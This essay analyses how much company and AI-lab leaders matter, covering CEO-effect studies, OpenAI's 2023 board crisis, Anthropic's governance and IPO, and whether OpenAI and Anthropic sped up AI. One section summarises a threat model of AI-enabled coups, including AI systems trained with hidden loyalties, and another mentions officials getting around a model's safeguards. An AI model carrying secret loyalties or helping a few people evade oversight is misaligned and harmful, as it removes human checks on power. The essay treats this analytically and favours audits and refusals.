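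The CEO effect measures how widely chief executives differ, and luck usually widens those differences, even though it cancels out in an average. Suppose chief executives' true effects on profitability have a standard deviation of 3 points, and lasting luck has a standard deviation of 4. The measured effects will have a standard deviation of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², and luck will account for 64% of their variance. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, similarly replied that better methods don't remove the problem once researchers make more realistic assumptions about chance.

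Berry and Fowler's shuffling test handles lasting luck better, because a run of good years is as likely to line up with a chief executive's tenure after the tenures are shuffled as before. They applied it to nearly 600 large American companies and nine measures, including profitability, investment and debt. Only the amount of cash a company held depended detectably on who was in charge. The test can detect leaders who matter, since it showed clear effects for coaches in every sport they examined, with coaches explaining roughly 20% to 30% of the variation in most results.

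In their simulations, the test usually detected effects that explained 15% of the variation but often missed those that explained around 5%. If chief executives of large American companies explained 22% of the differences in profitability, the test would very probably have detected it. It could easily have missed a smaller effect, closer to Fitza's estimate. As with democracies, the companies may also be choosing such similar people that changing the chief executive makes little difference.

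### Where leaders have room to act

Studies of Danish family firms and large American corporations might reach different conclusions about whether leaders matter because the leaders have different amounts of freedom. In 1987, the management scholars Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein called this freedom managerial discretion. They hoped to reconcile researchers who thought executives' choices shaped companies with those who thought habit, scarce resources and outside pressure left executives little choice.

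In their theory, discretion depends on the environment, the company and the leader's character. Executives have more discretion where demand is growing, products differ and nobody yet knows the best strategy, and less where every company sells much the same thing or a regulator sets prices. The head of a software company can therefore usually do more than the head of an electricity supplier. Large, old companies with expensive fixed equipment are harder to redirect than small, young ones. Character matters because some people see options that others in the same position would miss.

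Ownership also affects how much a leader matters. A founder who controls most of the votes can follow an unpopular plan for years, while a hired manager needs the board's continuing support. This may partly explain why Bennedsen and colleagues found larger effects in family-controlled firms. National rules and customs also make a difference. Craig Crossland and Hambrick found that CEOs had a larger effect in the United States than in Germany or Japan, where boards, banks and employees have traditionally had more say.

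Stronger competition should leave leaders less discretion, since a company with thin profits can't afford many of its leader's personal preferences. *Why Most Leaders Are Replaceable (Even Thomas Jefferson)* (2013) also lists competitors' responses among the things that reduce a leader's impact. The best evidence comes from American state laws of the 1980s and early 1990s that left managers better protected from shareholders by making hostile takeovers harder. The economists Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller found that profitability then fell in industries with little competition but hardly changed in competitive ones. Managers with strong competitors apparently couldn't use their new freedom to let standards slip.

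But this applies best to companies that already know what they should be doing. When companies compete to invent something, their leaders can reasonably make very different bets, and nobody can tell in advance which is right. AI labs compete in both ways. A lab leader can have wide discretion over which research to fund, but much less over how long to hold back a finished model when a rival is about to release one. The effect of competition on safety therefore depends partly on whether a precaution would delay the release of a finished model or can be taken during the research.

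### Leaders who resemble the alternatives

Even a leader with complete freedom changes little if anyone else in the post would have made the same choices. The political scientist Gautam Mukunda built a theory around this point. He measures a leader's impact against the most likely alternative, according to WilmingtonBiz.

Mukunda's (2011) Leader Filtration Theory holds that most organisations test candidates for years and reject those who don't fit. Ambitious people also change themselves to meet the criteria, Mukunda told Koch (2012) in *The making of a stellar president*. By the end, the finalists are so alike that it hardly matters who wins. Sometimes, though, a person reaches the top without this filtering, perhaps through a family connection, a crisis or a predecessor's early death. Such an "unfiltered" leader may do things that none of the alternatives would have done, if the job's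 constraints are weak enough to allow it.

If this is right, unfiltered leaders should be common among both the best and the worst. Mukunda tested this on American presidents, about half of whom he counts as unfiltered, so a group of ten would include about five by chance. According to Fortune's *Does experience really count for leaders?* (2012), unfiltered presidents made up seven of the ten that historians rank highest and eight of the ten ranked lowest.

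His case studies follow the same pattern. Thomas Jefferson, a filtered president, handled the Louisiana Purchase much as his rivals would have, while Abraham Lincoln, an unfiltered one, made decisions that his own rivals would not have made. Neville Chamberlain had come up through the British political system, and when he disagreed with the other possible prime ministers about appeasing Germany, policy followed their preferences, not his.

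The evidence has some weaknesses. There have been few presidents, historians may give extreme ranks to those who governed in dramatic times, and judging what an alternative president would have done requires guesswork. Fortune's reviewer, for example, doubted Mukunda's view that Jefferson played a minimal part in the Louisiana Purchase. Mukunda also studied eight leaders outside democratic politics, including business executives, and found that all eight were unfiltered. But he chose people who already had a reputation for changing history, so his sample doesn't show how many unfiltered leaders changed nothing.

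By Mukunda's standard, most of the people who built the frontier labs are unfiltered. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg each helped found a company and led it without rising through its ranks. Pichai and Kavukcuoglu are filtered, since both worked for others at Google or Google DeepMind for many years before taking charge. If the theory holds, replacing Hassabis with Kavukcuoglu should have made Google DeepMind more like what a typical senior Google executive would want. The founders' decisions should be harder to predict and less like those any likely successor would make.

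The founders were still filtered to some extent, because investors and researchers chose whom to back and many would-be founders never raised enough money to compete. More importantly, people who think nobody should build powerful AI don't usually start companies to build it. The founders are therefore a self-selected group who believe the work should go ahead, even though no board chose them for their management or their views on risk. They probably hold similar views on whether to build powerful AI, but differ much more on how to build it, when to stop and whom to trust.

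An unfiltered leader can help or harm an organisation. In the chapter *Beyond Politics*, Mukunda's 2012 book *Indispensable* contrasts Jamie Dimon, who saved JPMorgan Chase, with Albert Dunlap, who destroyed the appliance maker Sunbeam. Mukunda told the blogger Eric, in *Extended Interview*, that an unfiltered leader makes sense for an organisation that is already desperate or that could gain much more than it could lose, as in venture capital. An AI lab may look like a good gamble to its investors, who can lose only what they put in, but it looks much worse to everyone else if the losses could include a catastrophe.

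### From profits to safety

None of these studies examines the safety of a new technology, and leaders can matter for one outcome but not another. Berry and Fowler found no clear effect of American governors on incomes or employment in their states, but governors did affect state revenue and explained about 18% of the variation in property crime. *Do leaders matter?*, a separate analysis of governors from 1963 to 2019, attributes about 5% of the variation in state economic growth to governors, an effect small enough for the shuffling test to miss. Governors can change taxes and policing directly, but they have less control over a state's economy because it depends on millions of other people.

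Safety decisions at an AI lab seem closer to taxes and policing than to profit, because a chief executive can order another month of testing, while profit depends partly on how much customers spend. Studies of profit may therefore understate how much a lab leader matters for safety. But Berry and Fowler found that mayors had no detectable effect on crime, even though they appoint police chiefs, so formal authority over something doesn't guarantee that a leader will change it.

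The company studies also measure a chief executive's effect only on their own company. A chief executive who takes customers from a competitor raises one firm's profit and lowers another's, perhaps with no effect on the industry as a whole. A study of one careful lab would likewise miss any customers who moved to a less careful one.

Nobody can repeat these tests on AI labs, because the few labs at the frontier have seldom changed leaders. Jones and Olken needed 57 leaders' deaths to find a large effect on growth. They found no effect on wars, but warned that wars might be too rare for their test to detect one. Serious AI accidents would be rarer still. Suppose one lab leader accepts a 4% chance of a catastrophe every year and another accepts 2%. That difference matters a great deal, but even the riskier leader has about a two-in-three chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe.

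## How much freedom does the head of an AI lab have?

The head of an AI lab can order another month of testing, but other people can reverse that order or make it hard to sustain. The board can dismiss the chief executive, investors can withhold money, staff can resign, and the government can forbid a release. OpenAI's board, staff and investors used or threatened to use their powers within five days in November 2023, and the US government used its powers against Anthropic in June 2026.

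### Altman's dismissal and return

Formally, OpenAI's board had more power than almost any other in the technology industry. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's directors still controlled the company that made ChatGPT. Their duty was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to make money for shareholders. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and Altman had no special voting power.

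The board had six directors: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four could dismiss the chief executive. In October 2025 Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly to Altman. In a 52-page memo to the outside directors, Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

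On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors gave Microsoft almost no warning and gave the staff no examples of what Altman had done.

Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return while the directors looked for a replacement. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the directors offered Amodei the job or a merger with Anthropic, and that he declined both. It argues that by refusing, Amodei gave up as much as he could have to show he was serious about safety. Sutskever's testimony makes the refusal look less like a matter of principle. He recalled a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but did not know which side had approached the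 other first. He said it failed because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday night the directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.

Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them there would be jobs for everyone.

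By the night of Tuesday 21 November, the two sides had agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode. The review concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

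WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The dispute was therefore more about whether the board could supervise Altman than about whether OpenAI should slow down.

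### Did OpenAI need Altman?

The simplest reading of Sam Altman's dismissal and return at OpenAI is that he was irreplaceable. More than nine in ten employees threatened to leave unless he returned, including one of the board members who had dismissed him, and two interim chief executives together lasted less than a week.

But the letter is weaker evidence of loyalty to Altman than it looks. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the deal in doubt. Nadella's promise to hire them all also meant that a researcher who left with 700 colleagues risked much less than one who resigned alone and lost a job and perhaps a fortune in shares. Many signatories may have cared more about keeping OpenAI together than about keeping Altman in particular.

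The directors also handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The dismissal might have succeeded if the directors had explained their reasons, warned Microsoft and had a respected successor ready.

On another reading, Altman mattered less than the money and the staff, and the same work would have continued with them at Microsoft. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to use its models, so a move would have caused some months of confusion but probably not much more disruption. This reading better explains why the reversal was so quick. By Monday, the directors were choosing between bringing Altman back and losing almost all of OpenAI's staff, and the research looked likely to continue either way.

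Neither reading can settle how much Altman himself mattered, because he would have led the work at Microsoft too. A fairer test would be a departure in which the staff stayed, as happened when OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever, left in May 2024 and its chief technology officer, Murati, left in September 2024. Both founded rival companies, but OpenAI went on to set ten of the next 13 records on Epoch AI's index. It could evidently manage without them, but there has been no comparable test for its chief executive.

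The two outcomes would have differed much more in who controlled the technology. If the staff had left, one of the world's largest listed companies would have directed their work, and no nonprofit board would have overseen it.

The episode is also weak evidence about how free Altman would have been to slow down. Employees and investors protected a leader who was making OpenAI bigger and their shares more valuable. If Altman had tried to stop training new models, he would have threatened the value of those shares, and some of the same people might have wanted the board to remove him.

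### Who has the votes

A leader's legal position doesn't settle how much freedom they have either, because a board can have the right to dismiss a leader and still be unable to keep them out. The 2024 LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites OpenAI as a reason not to assume that the real power structure in an AI company matches the one on paper. Legal arrangements still determine who can try to remove a leader, and they differ a great deal between labs.

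| Lab | Who can dismiss its head | Votes the head controls |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace | More than half, with less than 15% of the shares |
| SpaceXAI | The board of its parent, SpaceX | Musk holds shares with extra votes |
| Anthropic | A board that a trust and the founders elect between them | Amodei is one of seven founders who share 50.1% |
| OpenAI | A board that the OpenAI Foundation appoints | No special votes |
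| Google DeepMind | Google's chief executive | None |

Zuckerberg and Musk are the hardest to remove. Zuckerberg can outvote every other shareholder combined, so Meta's directors can advise him but can hardly force him to do anything. Kavukcuoglu, at Google DeepMind, is in the opposite position. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the lab's founders negotiated for years for more legal independence until Google ended the talks in 2021. The lab's head depends on Pichai, who depends on a board and on Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Page and Brin together hold about half the votes in Alphabet, Google's parent company.

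OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned only about a quarter of the company but kept the right to appoint and remove its directors. A safety committee at the foundation can also stop the company from releasing a model. The foundation's power over Altman is much like the old board's, and it is weak in the same way if the staff side with him. At first, most directors sat on both boards, so the foundation was not very independent of the company it supervised. A critic of the arrangement told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if it hurt a future share offering.

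Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has the most complicated arrangements. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. When the trust was set up, the trustees could choose one of five directors, rising in stages to three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which companies file before selling shares to the public in the US, says the trust generally has the authority to elect and remove most of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

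The trust's board majority is less secure than it looks. The trust elects three directors, and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three more. The trust also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but it needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). If dismissing Amodei takes four votes out of seven, the trust's three directors would need the vote of a director the founders had accepted.

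Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management. Their only strong power is choosing directors, and that power is limited. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, also thinks the trustees look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. They include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

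Amodei's colleagues constrain him more than the trust or the public does. Any four of the seven founders can decide how the group casts its joint vote, so Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, need two of the others. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most founders can't agree, their joint vote is cast in the same proportions as the public's shares. The joint vote lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amodei is therefore very secure as long as the founders stay on good terms.

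### Bills and shareholders

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from that sale and a private one alongside it. The new shareholders have almost no say, and Anthropic warned them in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Investors often accept such terms. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

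Public shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of its employees' shares. The company will probably have to ask investors for patience in its first years on the stock market while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether American labs would loosen their safeguards if Chinese models with fewer restrictions took their customers.

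Being a public benefit corporation gives Anthropic's directors some protection. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this with Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest as well. However, the law governing such corporations also lets directors accept a high offer or approve a faster release, because it requires them to balance the two interests without fixing the weight of each.

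Anthropic's spending commitments may limit Amodei more than its shareholders do. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing in early November disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments, third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Some of the payments run to 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be cancelled, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That leaves about $682 billion in firmer commitments, or ten years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

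A company with these obligations has to grow. If Amodei stopped training new models, customers would keep paying for the existing ones for a while, but those models would lose value as OpenAI and Google released better ones, and the company would still have to pay its bills. Voting control can't protect a founder from that. But the commitments make it much harder to stop than to change course. Anthropic could use the same chips for safety research or for serving customers, and the large sum it has just raised would cover some months of lower growth.

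Some of Anthropic's creditors also have other interests. Google, which put about $10 billion into the November sale, also supplies Anthropic with computing power and owns one of its main competitors. Broadcom, which supplies equipment and offers to finance Anthropic's payments for it, bought about $1 billion in shares. Google's shares carry no votes, but it could still create difficulties for Anthropic as a supplier.

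Mowshowitz concluded from the first filing that Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. In his reading, Anthropic offers to let outside evaluators work inside the company but wants the other parts of any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. It also tells investors that it will lose to competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. An executive who has told investors this will find it harder to explain a unilateral pause to them.

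Within weeks of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite decisions about going public, although they had similar models and the same competitors. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding off on a share offering that year while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic went ahead, and Karpf wrote that month that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". This difference is hard to explain if competition dictates everything a lab does.

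But OpenAI may have had other reasons to postpone its share offering, including its unusual structure and the risk of a disappointing price. Postponing an offering is also easier than postponing a model, because the company can still raise money from private investors. The decision is good evidence that Altman could choose when OpenAI went public, but much weaker evidence that he could safely let a competitor get ahead.

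### The order of 12 June 2026

A government can stop a lab much faster than investors can. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a limited group of users. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive ordering it to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

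Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, and left its other models running. The government had not explicitly demanded this, but Anthropic argued that it was the order's net effect, because the company had to comply immediately and would otherwise have had to separate foreign users from American ones. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm called the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

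The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Officials had reportedly found ways around the model's safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic understood that the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses without any trick. This is the company's own defence, and the government may have had information it did not share.

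Amodei had very little choice about complying, because US law allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilfully breaking export controls. He could choose how to comply, whether to object in public and whether to go to court, as Anthropic had done that spring in its dispute with the Pentagon. The company switched the models off, objected the same evening and negotiated. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had lost 18 days of sales of its best model, when a lead over OpenAI lasted only a few months.

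Amodei agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous releases. Anthropic repeated this in its statement, but asked for a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules. It also warned that the standard behind this order, if applied to everyone, would halt almost all new releases by frontier labs. Anthropic meant this as a criticism, but it also shows that the government can stop all the American labs at once, which no lab leader can do. In June it stopped only one, and the others could keep selling.

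### If AI does the staff's work

In 2023, OpenAI's employees had power because the company could not build models without them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* about what happens when that is no longer true. People who seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse, stall or warn somebody. AI that can do these jobs would make the workers' consent unnecessary.

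"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could help a few people seize power. The head of a company or government could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person alone. Someone with access to the training process could give an AI system a secret loyalty, which would remain hidden after armies and ministries had started to rely on the system. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning. This last danger is greatest if AI speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become a very large lead in capability.

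The argument also applies to much less dramatic decisions. Today, a chief executive who wants to skip a safety test needs engineers to prepare the release, and some of them may object, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI agents prepare the release, one instruction may be enough. The leader's judgement then matters more, because fewer people are in a position to stop a bad decision.

A company can train its AI to refuse to help anyone break the law or evade the company's own rules. Such a model might be a better check on a leader than an employee who needs the salary. Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules of this kind, along with outside audits for hidden loyalties and access to powerful systems for more than one group. But a leader who controls training can remove the refusals unless other people can see what is happening and stop it.

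A small remaining staff might also have more power than today's larger one. Suppose AI does 90% of a lab's work and people do the other 10%. If AI can take over the human work at slightly lower quality, a walkout by all employees reduces the lab's output by at most a tenth. But if the lab can't finish anything without that work, the walkout stops everything. At a lab the size of OpenAI in 2023, 77 people could then have the power that used to require 770. Which case applies depends on whether the remaining human work is approval and judgement, which a leader might bypass, or technical work that AI still can't do.

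Even a leader with no human staff would need chips, electricity and permission to operate. The June order took effect within hours, and loyal AI agents would not have helped Amodei avoid it unless he was prepared to break the law. Competing labs with similar AI would also limit a leader, though less if one lab had pulled far ahead.

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which protected Altman from the board that had the legal duty to restrain him. This casts doubt on whether employees restrain the head of a lab. Their threat would have been much weaker if AI had been doing most of OpenAI's research. The directors could have kept the models running under Shear, the interim CEO, and employees who moved to Microsoft would have left those models behind.

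Automation may therefore strengthen whoever legally controls the models and computers, who is not always the chief executive. At Meta, and probably at SpaceXAI, the chief executive does have that control, so the worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* applies fully. At Anthropic, control lies mainly with the seven founders acting together. At OpenAI, it lies with the foundation's board, which could find it easier to dismiss a chief executive than the previous board did, provided the AI systems take instructions from the board and not only from the chief executive.

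## Did the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic change how AI developed?

People deciding whether to found a lab have more freedom than people running one, because they don't yet have a board, employees or bills for chips. Since 2010, founders have started four of today's main labs, three of them in reaction to a lab that already existed.

### From DeepMind to xAI

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI. Musk invested early and later said he had wanted to keep an eye on the technology. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about £400 million. Hassabis wanted Google's computing power, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of weapons.

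Musk had tried to stop the sale. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he was alarmed that AGI might end up with a "giant, private and rapacious company". He had also quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page about whether people should matter more than machines. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk, testifying in April 2026, traced OpenAI's whole story to Page calling him a "specieist".

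Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk on 25 May 2015. The complaint quotes the email, in which Altman said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with some kind of nonprofit holding the technology for the world, and said the project would "aggressively support all regulation". OpenAI opened that December. Both sides relied on the founding emails when Musk's claims against the company went to trial. The jury rejected the claims in May 2026 without ruling on their merits, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

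Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and led its work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and six colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. They no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to put safety first as the technology became more powerful and profitable.

Musk had given up on OpenAI earlier. In 2018 he wrote that only his car company, Tesla, could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even Tesla would probably fail, according to Fortune (2024). He left OpenAI's board that February. In March 2023 he registered xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That July he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic. By November, xAI was offering Grok, a ChatGPT competitor, Fortune (2023) reported. In his complaint, Musk says he made xAI a public benefit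 corporation because of the danger from AGI, but xAI had already given up that status when his lawyers filed the complaint.

### How each founding added a competitor

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all believed that powerful AI was coming anyway and that they could handle it better than whoever was ahead. Each new lab then gave the next founder another competitor to worry about. In 2015, Altman could name only one serious rival. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast as any one company. Those others included OpenAI, where he had led research, and xAI, which existed partly because Musk had fallen out with OpenAI. DeepMind doesn't fit this pattern, because its founders had almost no competitors when they started.

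Altman may still have been right that nobody could stop AI, but that didn't mean it would arrive soon, and in 2015 very few organisations were able to build it. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told its staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In a simple model where every lab has the same constant chance of success, a second lab halves the average wait for powerful AI, while a fifth shortens it by only 20%. Both someone who enters a nearly empty field and someone who joins a crowded one can say that AI is coming anyway, but the first changes the timing much more.

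OpenAI's founding may also have ended a chance to cooperate. DeepMind's ethics board, which included Musk, met at SpaceX in August 2015. Four months later Musk helped launch OpenAI, a competitor, and the board reportedly never met again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, has argued that OpenAI's launch destroyed an early spirit of cooperation among researchers. He may be right, but Google never gave the board any real power and later refused DeepMind's requests for more independence. Altman and Musk had some reason to doubt that Google would restrain itself.

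The emails show that OpenAI and DeepMind were competing for researchers from the day OpenAI launched. That day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016, Musk urged his colleagues to pay whatever top researchers cost, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He also feared that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Tom's Hardware.

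Hassabis thought OpenAI was making AI more dangerous. In January 2016 he warned Musk that publishing AI openly would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk. Sutskever replied to his OpenAI colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk agreed. OpenAI's openness had seemed to be the main difference between it and Google, but at least two of its founders already saw it as temporary.

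### Would language models have come later without OpenAI?

Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in 2017. It is less clear whether Google would have built a huge language model and released a chatbot without OpenAI. Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, said that Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little after that paper. He also said that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things, and that "OpenAI ran with it", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. This is fairly good evidence, because a company's co-founder has little reason to invent such a mistake. However, he was speaking years later, and ChatGPT's success may have made the missed opportunity look more obvious than it was.

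The sizes of early language models roughly show how far ahead OpenAI was, because a model with more parameters can usually learn more if it has enough data.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
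| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |

Between August 2019 and February 2020, the largest model from any company other than OpenAI doubled in size. If it had kept doubling every six months, another company would have reached GPT-3's size around October 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI did. That estimate is based on very few models, and it may be too short, because Nvidia based Megatron-LM, the August 2019 model, on GPT-2 and might not have built it without OpenAI's example.

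Other evidence suggests that the delay would have been shorter. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, only about six months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and kept it private for a year. In June 2020, Google described a translation system with 600 billion parameters, though it used only a small fraction of them for each word. Google's engineers could clearly build very large models. But before GPT-3 they had less reason to think a general language model of that size would be worth the expense, because nobody had shown that one could learn new tasks from a few examples in its instructions.

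A public chatbot would probably have appeared at about the same time without OpenAI. Google had a chatbot called Meena by January 2020. After Google declined to release their work, two of Meena's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. Anthropic also had a chatbot that year but held it back for fear of starting a race, according to Singh's *Anthropic* (2026). However, Anthropic would not have existed without OpenAI.

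None of the other chatbots had as large an effect as ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users within two months. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT caught Google off guard. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, less than four months after ChatGPT. It must already have had most of the technology, so OpenAI mainly changed Google's willingness to release it. Character.AI might eventually have had the same effect on Google, but it was a small company offering conversations with invented characters. ChatGPT could write essays and code, so it threatened Google's search business more directly.

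My best guess from this evidence is that language models as capable as GPT-3 would otherwise have arrived one to two years later, and that the commercial rush after ChatGPT would have been delayed by about as long. The evidence that Google was hesitant is stronger than the evidence for any specific length of delay, and nothing suggests a delay of a decade.

The effect of an early start can also fade if other labs would have caught up using the same chips and data, or grow if the start attracts money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion to $47.5 billion in the financial year after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that OpenAI's effect grew for at least a while.

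OpenAI also influenced people at its competitors. Brin had retired shortly before the Covid pandemic. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalled that an OpenAI employee at a party asked him what he was doing with himself during the greatest transformation in the history of computer science. Brin went back to working on AI at Google.

OpenAI's clearest effect was on which company led. Altman had wanted someone other than Google to be first, and OpenAI went on to set most of the recent records on Epoch AI's index. But Altman has said that Google could have smashed OpenAI if Google had taken it seriously in 2023, according to *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

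### Would AI be slower without Anthropic?

If Anthropic's founders had not started a company, many of them would probably have kept working on AI at OpenAI. OpenAI would then have kept the people who led GPT-3, and perhaps had more people in senior roles who wanted to slow down. This would have made OpenAI stronger, so it is hard to tell whether the field would have moved more slowly without Anthropic.

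Anthropic's own models seem to have had little direct effect on the frontier until recently. They rarely led that index before Claude Fable 5.2, which OpenAI soon matched. Anthropic was early with some products. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor, and OpenAI followed three months later. All this is fairly strong evidence that other labs would soon have made the same advances, but it doesn't account for how much competition from Anthropic sped them up, which nobody has measured.

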